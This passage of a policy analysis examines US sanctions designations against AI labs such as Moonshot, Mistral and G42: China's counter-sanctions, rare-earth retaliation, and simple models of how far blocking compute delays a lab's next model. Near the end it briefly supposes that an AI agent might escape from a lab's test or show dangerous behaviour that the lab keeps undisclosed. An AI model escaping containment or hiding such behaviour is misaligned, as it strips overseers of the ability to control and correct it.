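On May 2, 2026, China's commerce ministry used the Blocking Rules for the first time. It forbade everyone in China to comply with US sanctions on five refineries that the Treasury had blocked over Iranian oil. Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) explains that the order also binds foreign companies' Chinese subsidiaries, regardless of the companies' global policies. Offenders risk warnings, correction orders and fines, and the refineries can sue them for damages.

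The US had already threatened the refineries' banks. Asia Times (2026) reported that in late April OFAC said it was ready to use secondary sanctions against foreign banks that supported Iran's activities. Treasury Secretary Bessent also said the US had warned two Chinese banks, which he did not name, according to The Standard's *China asks banks to pause new loans to US sanctioned refiners*.

By May 7 China's bank regulator had advised the largest banks to suspend new loans to the five refineries, including loans in yuan, while they reviewed their exposure. Bloomberg Law's *China Asks Banks to Pause New Loans to US-Sanctioned Refiner* (2026) relies on unnamed sources for this and describes a temporary pause, but it is the best available evidence of what Beijing does when its own order could make a major bank lose its dollar business. The refineries also had trouble receiving crude oil.

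Beijing might do more for a leading AI lab than for a refinery. It could, for example, ask a state bank with little foreign business to lend to the lab while the larger banks stayed away. Dealing with the refineries also carried a risk of secondary sanctions over Iran, which dealing with a lab blocked under the trade-secrets law might not.

#### Companies caught between two laws

Suppose the US blocks Moonshot and China answers with an order like the one for the refineries. US law would require Amazon to cut off Moonshot, but Amazon's Chinese subsidiary could break Chinese law by helping. Alibaba would face a Chinese penalty if it dropped Moonshot because of the sanctions, and perhaps an American one if it did not. The Chinese fine might be small, since the rules set no amount, but Beijing has many other ways to put pressure on Alibaba.

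Squire Patton Boggs notes that a company in this position can ask China's commerce ministry for an exemption or OFAC for a licence. It might get neither. It could also drop the customer and give a different reason, as European companies did in Iran, although Moonshot could challenge that reason in a Chinese court.

Two lawsuits are testing how much this could cost banks. In 2023 Haiyue Energy, a Chinese state-controlled company, tried to send about $40 million to a Hong Kong oil supplier through two US banks, which never completed the transfers. OFAC later blocked the supplier. In early 2026 Haiyue sued the banks' Chinese subsidiaries in Beijing and Shanghai for the money plus interest. If it wins, any US bank with a Chinese subsidiary could have to repay money that US law required it to freeze. That would make such banks more reluctant to handle payments connected to a blocked lab, but it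 would not allow them to process those payments.

### Would Chinese retaliation deter the United States?

China's strongest leverage is its control of rare earths, metals used in magnets, lasers and electronics. It mines about 70% of the world's supply and processes about 90%. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them. In October it added five more and extended its controls to some foreign products that contain Chinese material. One of the five is erbium, which amplifies light in the long fibre-optic cables between data centres.

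President Trump responded by threatening a 100% tariff and export controls on critical software, but the two governments then agreed to a truce. China suspended its October controls on rare earths for a year, and the US suspended a new rule that extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. China's controls had therefore led the US to suspend a rule that affected thousands of Chinese companies.

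The Netherlands also backed down in part. On September 30, 2025, the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia, a chipmaker in Nijmegen owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. China then blocked Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting finished chips, which alarmed European carmakers, and the Dutch suspended their order in November. But a Dutch court kept Wingtech's voting rights under an independent administrator, and in May 2026 Wingtech sued Nexperia in China for about $1.2 billion.

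China has been much more restrained about small designations. On November 5, 2026, the US sanctioned two Chinese companies over Cuba, and China's commerce ministry said it reserved the right to respond (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese firms* (2026)). Two days after that protest, China extended its suspension of the October rare-earth controls until January 10, 2027, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). It also extended a suspension of measures against some American companies on its Unreliable Entity List (Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026)).

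China responded in much the same way after the US restricted remote access to chips. On November 17, it threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). A week later, it extended until January 27 another suspension, of its controls on sales of certain minerals to the US (The News International, *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war*, 2026).

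Retaliation would probably make blocking a leading lab more damaging for the US without ruling it out. Beijing is unlikely to give up a trade truce over a small company like Zhisuan. Moonshot or DeepSeek would matter more to it, and the US has already held off adding DeepSeek to the Entity List for fear of a dispute. Blocking Alibaba would hurt so many investors and customers on both sides that the threat of retaliation might well prevent it.

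Because the extensions are short, the timing of a designation also matters. One in early January would come just as China was deciding whether to renew its suspensions, while one soon after a renewal would be harder for Beijing to respond to. Washington could also limit the consequences for itself by leaving out the secondary-sanctions warning or allowing a long wind-down, but either would make the designation less damaging to the lab.

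#### The AI talks

In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The US still blocked the five companies in October. Xinhua reported that China's commerce ministry protested and, in the same statement, urged Washington to make good use of the dialogue. The ministry evidently did not consider the sanctions a reason to end the talks.

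If the US designated a leading Chinese lab, China might suspend the two countries' AI dialogue, as it suspended nuclear arms-control talks in 2024 over an unrelated dispute about US weapons sales to Taiwan. The US could then lose a way to learn about a dangerous AI incident in China. The dialogue could also make a designation less likely if officials used it to settle complaints about distillation first, but neither government has said that sanctions are on the dialogue's agenda.

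## How far would a designation slow a lab?

A designation would probably delay a Chinese lab's next major model by weeks or months more than US export rules already do. A state-backed lab in the Gulf could be delayed much longer. The French developer Mistral could carry on for a year or so with chips it already owns. A designation would seldom stop a training run that had already begun. These estimates are rough because labs rarely publish how much compute they have or how much of their work depends on it.

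### A simple estimate

Let T be the usual time between a lab's major models, f the share of that time that depends on compute, and s the share of its compute that the lab loses. The new time between models is:

T × [(1 − f) + f/(1 − s)]

Suppose a project normally takes a lab six months, half of that time depends on compute, and the lab loses three-quarters of its compute. Three months of work, such as collecting data, take as long as before. The other three months take four times as long because the lab has only a quarter of its compute left, so the project takes 15 months in total.

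The table gives the new time in months for other values, all of them illustrative.

| Share of time that depends on compute | Loses 25% | Loses 50% | Loses 75% | Loses 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6.5 | 7.5 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| 50% | 7 | 9 | 15 | 33 |
| 75% | 7.5 | 10.5 | 19.5 | 46.5 |
| 100% | 8 | 12 | 24 | 60 |

Moonshot expects developing a model to take 12 months or more, instead of the usual six, if it loses all its computing power abroad, according to unnamed people cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If all of the development time depended on compute, a doubling would mean that half of Moonshot's compute was abroad. If only half of the time depended on compute, two-thirds of the compute would have to be abroad.

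A lab can also keep to its schedule by releasing a less ambitious model. The Business Times reports that the November export rule could push Zhipu's overdue GLM-5.5 into 2027. On November 23 Zhipu instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times that size. If that claim is overstated, part of the slowdown has taken the form of a weaker model rather than a later release.

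### Adding replacement chips

Replacement chips help most when a lab has very few left. In the 15-month example, replacing a third of the lost compute would cut the time to nine months. Replacing another third would save only two more months, and the last third would save one.

The chips also have to arrive in time. If the first third of them arrived four months after the lab started computing, the model would take 11 months instead of nine. Chinese-made chips would take even longer to become useful, because the lab would have to adapt its software.

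### Adding more efficient training

Labs keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute, usually called algorithmic progress. Estimates of its speed differ enormously:

- *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* puts it at about 1.6-fold a year when the data and the size of the model stay fixed.
- *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold a year among open models.
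- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. This is closest to a blocked lab's position, but the result depends partly on weights that the author chose subjectively.

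If methods improve by a factor of g each year, a month of computing achieves more at the end of a long delay than at the beginning. A stage that normally takes m months then takes x months, where:

g^(x/12) = 1 + [g^(m/12) − 1]/(1 − s)

In the example, m is three months and s is 75%.

| Annual efficiency gain | Compute stage, in months | Total, in months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 15 |
| 1.6-fold | 10.3 | 13.3 |
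| Threefold | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Tenfold | 7.4 | 10.4 |
| 60-fold | 6.1 | 9.1 |

Even at the highest estimate, the lab takes three months longer than usual, because its normal six-month schedule already benefits from better methods.

A blocked lab might gain less than the table suggests. It cannot easily change its methods in the middle of a training run. Epoch AI thinks that much of the progress comes from better data, including answers from stronger models, which a blocked lab may find harder to collect. Some methods also work better at larger scale. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 6 times as efficient as its predecessor in small experiments and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. A lab limited to smaller runs may miss part of such gains. But it can copy the methods its rivals publish and avoid paying for the experiments itself.

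### The leading labs keep moving

A designated lab that finishes its planned model late may still be behind, because the leaders' training runs may have grown in the meantime. The compute used in the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). At that rate, the leaders' runs would more than triple in size during a nine-month delay. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts the growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.

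*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) offers a way to check the simple formula. An AI agent's "time horizon" is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the agent can complete half the time. From 2019 to 2025, this doubled about every seven months. In the paper's model, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving compute's growth rate would stretch the doubling time to 14 months.

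Suppose a lab starts level with the leaders and its compute then grows at half their rate. After 28 months, the leaders' time horizon has doubled four times and the lab's only twice. The lab is then 14 months behind, and the gap keeps widening.

A single loss of compute, by contrast, causes a delay that doesn't grow. If the lab loses three-quarters of its chips but then grows its compute fivefold a year like everyone else, it needs about ten months to get back to its old level and stays about that far behind. The simple formula gave a delay of nine months for the same loss, so the two methods roughly agree.

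Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute, not researchers, limits the discovery of new methods. They tested part of their model on two families of open models and do not consider the evidence decisive. Their model may also be too pessimistic about a single lab that can learn from everyone else's research.

### Four kinds of lab

The table ranks what each kind of lab depends on, with the most serious dependency first.

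| Lab | Dependency | Severity | Speed of loss | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Chinese lab | Chips rented abroad | High | Days to weeks | Hard, as Chinese clouds are short of chips |
| | Sales through American companies | Medium | Days | Partly, through Chinese and direct customers |
| | Foreign investors | Medium | Months | Fairly easy, with state money |
| Lab inside a Chinese group | Its parent's compute and cash | High | Weeks, if the parent over-complies | Hard |
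| | Chips abroad | Medium | Weeks | Partly, from the parent's data centres |
| | Foreign customers | Low | Days | Easy, from the parent's profits |
| Mistral | New Nvidia chips | High | A year or more | Very hard |
| | American customers, above all Microsoft | High | Days | Hard |
| | American investors | Medium | At the next funding round | Partly, from Europe and Asia |
| State-backed Gulf lab | Data centres run by American companies | High | Hours to days | Hard |
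| | New American chips | High | Months | Very hard |
| | Foreign lenders and co-investors | Low | Months | Easy, with state money |

#### An independent Chinese lab

Suppose a lab like Moonshot has lost half of its compute to the November export rule. With f at 50%, it already needs nine months for a new model. If the Treasury then blocks the lab and it loses another tenth of its original compute, from small contracts that the rule still allowed, the designation adds only six weeks, for a total of 10.5 months.

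If a Chinese cloud company also dropped the lab out of caution and the total loss reached 75%, the time would rise to 15 months, six of them because of the designation. The delay therefore depends more on companies like Alibaba than on the remaining American suppliers.

#### A lab inside a large Chinese group

Alibaba's and Tencent's AI units can use their parents' data centres, but they may also rely on chips abroad. The Business Times cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor. If a unit lost a quarter of its compute and its parent replaced none of it, its next model would take seven months instead of six.

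That assumes the parent keeps supplying the unit. Even if the US blocked Alibaba itself, the company could still give its AI researchers priority access to the chips it owned.

#### Mistral

Mistral trained Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters, on 4,000 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres (Franzen, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, 2026). The training took about two months. The company has borrowed $830 million to buy 13,800 Nvidia chips (Laurent, *Mistral réunit 722 millions d’euros pour financer l’achat de 13 800 GPU*, 2026). If those chips are as fast as the ones used for Large 4, and training speeds up in proportion to the number of chips, they could repeat the run in about 17 days.

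A designation could even give Mistral more compute at first. In July 2026 Microsoft agreed to pay to use Mistral's chips in Europe, in a deal that Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft strikes 'multi-billion dollar' deal for Mistral's AI computing power* describes as worth billions of dollars. A designation would force Microsoft out of the deal, and Mistral could then train its own models on the chips set aside for Microsoft. But Mistral would lose money it needs for growth. Stanciuc (2026), in *Microsoft to fund Mistral’s European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*, reports that Microsoft is financing new computing capacity without taking new shares.

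Other investors might struggle to fill the gap. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* announced a €3 billion funding round led by Samsung Electronics, at a valuation of more than €21 billion. The American participants included Andreessen Horowitz, General Catalyst, BlackRock and Nvidia. A designation would bar all four from investing again. It would not bar Samsung, ASML or BNP Paribas, but they have large American businesses to protect. Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank, would be a safer source but would provide less money.

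Mistral's next model might therefore arrive almost on time. The one after that would be harder to build, since nobody in Europe makes a substitute for Nvidia's newest chips.

#### A state-backed Gulf lab

The Emirati company G42 has plenty of money and electricity but relies on American companies for much of what else it needs. It is building Stargate UAE, a large data centre in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate.

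A designation could have ended two Emirati training runs within hours because they used machines run by American companies. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a state research body in Abu Dhabi, trained its Falcon 180B model on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips in Amazon's cloud. G42 trained its Arabic model Jais on a supercomputer in California built by the American chipmaker Cerebras.

More of the chips are now in the Gulf, where a lab could keep running those it owned and operated itself. If it still lost three-quarters of its compute, its next model would take 15 months under the same assumptions. But blocking G42 would also disrupt OpenAI's and Oracle's plans in Abu Dhabi, so Washington has a strong reason not to do it. American officials can put pressure on G42 with less disruption by holding back its next chip licence.

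### Which goals could a designation achieve?

The US government might want to stop a training run, delay the next model, or keep a lab away from the frontier for years.

A training run is hardest to stop when the lab owns its chips, because they need electricity and engineers but no continuing permission from Nvidia. A two-month run like Mistral's could also finish before the designation disrupted the lab's payments or supplies. Chip failures would not stop the run either. At the failure rate Meta recorded with Llama 3, a run on 4,000 chips would be interrupted about 110 times in two months. The lab could handle most interruptions by restarting from a recent checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, and would need only a modest stock of spare chips.

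A training run in an American cloud is much easier to stop if OFAC allows no wind-down period. With a three-month wind-down like the one for MiraclePlus, a two-month run could finish. Even without one, a lab that regularly copied its checkpoints to a machine in its own country could resume the run there, though more slowly.

A designation is more likely to delay the next model, especially if it comes when a lab is about to sign a large contract for chips. A lab that has just received its chips may already have enough for a whole generation of models.

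To keep a Chinese lab behind for years, the United States would have to keep slowing the growth of the lab's compute. That depends mainly on export controls and on how many chips Chinese factories can make. A designation can reduce one lab's share of the Chinese supply, but the chips that lab loses will probably go to another Chinese lab. The blocked lab could then start again from that rival's published weights. Blocking is more likely to have a lasting effect on Mistral or G42, which have no large domestic chipmaker. Even so, Sberbank has kept building models through four years of blocking sanctions, though it is some way behind the leaders.

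### Would sanctions make China more self-sufficient?

Critics of technology controls argue that the controls push China to replace American products sooner. In early 2025 *Silent Saboteurs*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, said that US policy seemed to treat this as "an implicitly accepted cost". Rhodium also described a version of the argument from Dutch and Japanese makers of chipmaking equipment. They said that if they stopped servicing their machines in China, Chinese engineers trained on those machines would take over the work, and the companies would no longer see how the factories were progressing.

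If one lab were blocked from using Nvidia's chips and switched to Huawei's, Huawei could pass on any software fixes the lab needed to all its other customers. That could make Huawei's chips more attractive even to labs that were still free to use Nvidia's.

A designation would do much less for China's supply of chips. The main limit on Huawei's output is the supply of memory rather than demand, and Beijing already holds back imports of Nvidia chips to help Chinese suppliers. Adding one sanctioned lab as a customer would change neither. The argument that restrictions help build rival suppliers is therefore stronger against broad export controls than against a single designation. It might apply more to Europe, where blocking Mistral would give governments a reason to fund a chip industry, which they have so far mostly left to others, though a rival to Nvidia would take many years to develop.

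### Would outsiders learn less about the lab's safety work?

A designation would also cut off some American safety testing. Franzen reports that Mistral planned about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities before publishing Large 4's weights. Mistral says Booz Allen, an American contractor, tested how well the model could find security flaws in source code. Booz Allen would need a licence to do such work for a blocked lab.

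Outsiders can still test a published model without the lab's help. When Mistral tested several open models on harmful requests about cyberattacks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused 51%, Kimi K3 94% and Large 4 97%. Mistral has an interest in the result, but anyone with enough computing power can run the same kind of test.

Published weights reveal much less about what happens inside a lab. They do not show whether it abandoned an earlier version because of dangerous behaviour, how it controls models that its own staff use, or whether an agent has escaped from a test. Outsiders learn such things mainly from the lab. Chinese labs may tell American researchers little of this today, in which case a designation would cut off less information. But it would make it harder for those labs to start sharing more.

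OFAC could reduce this loss with a general licence for safety testing and incident reports. The licence would have to exclude help that makes the model more capable, which is sometimes hard to separate from safety work. For example, an American tester who reports that a model writes faulty code also tells the lab what to improve. OFAC could let testers report dangerous behaviour to the lab while forbidding them to help fix anything else.
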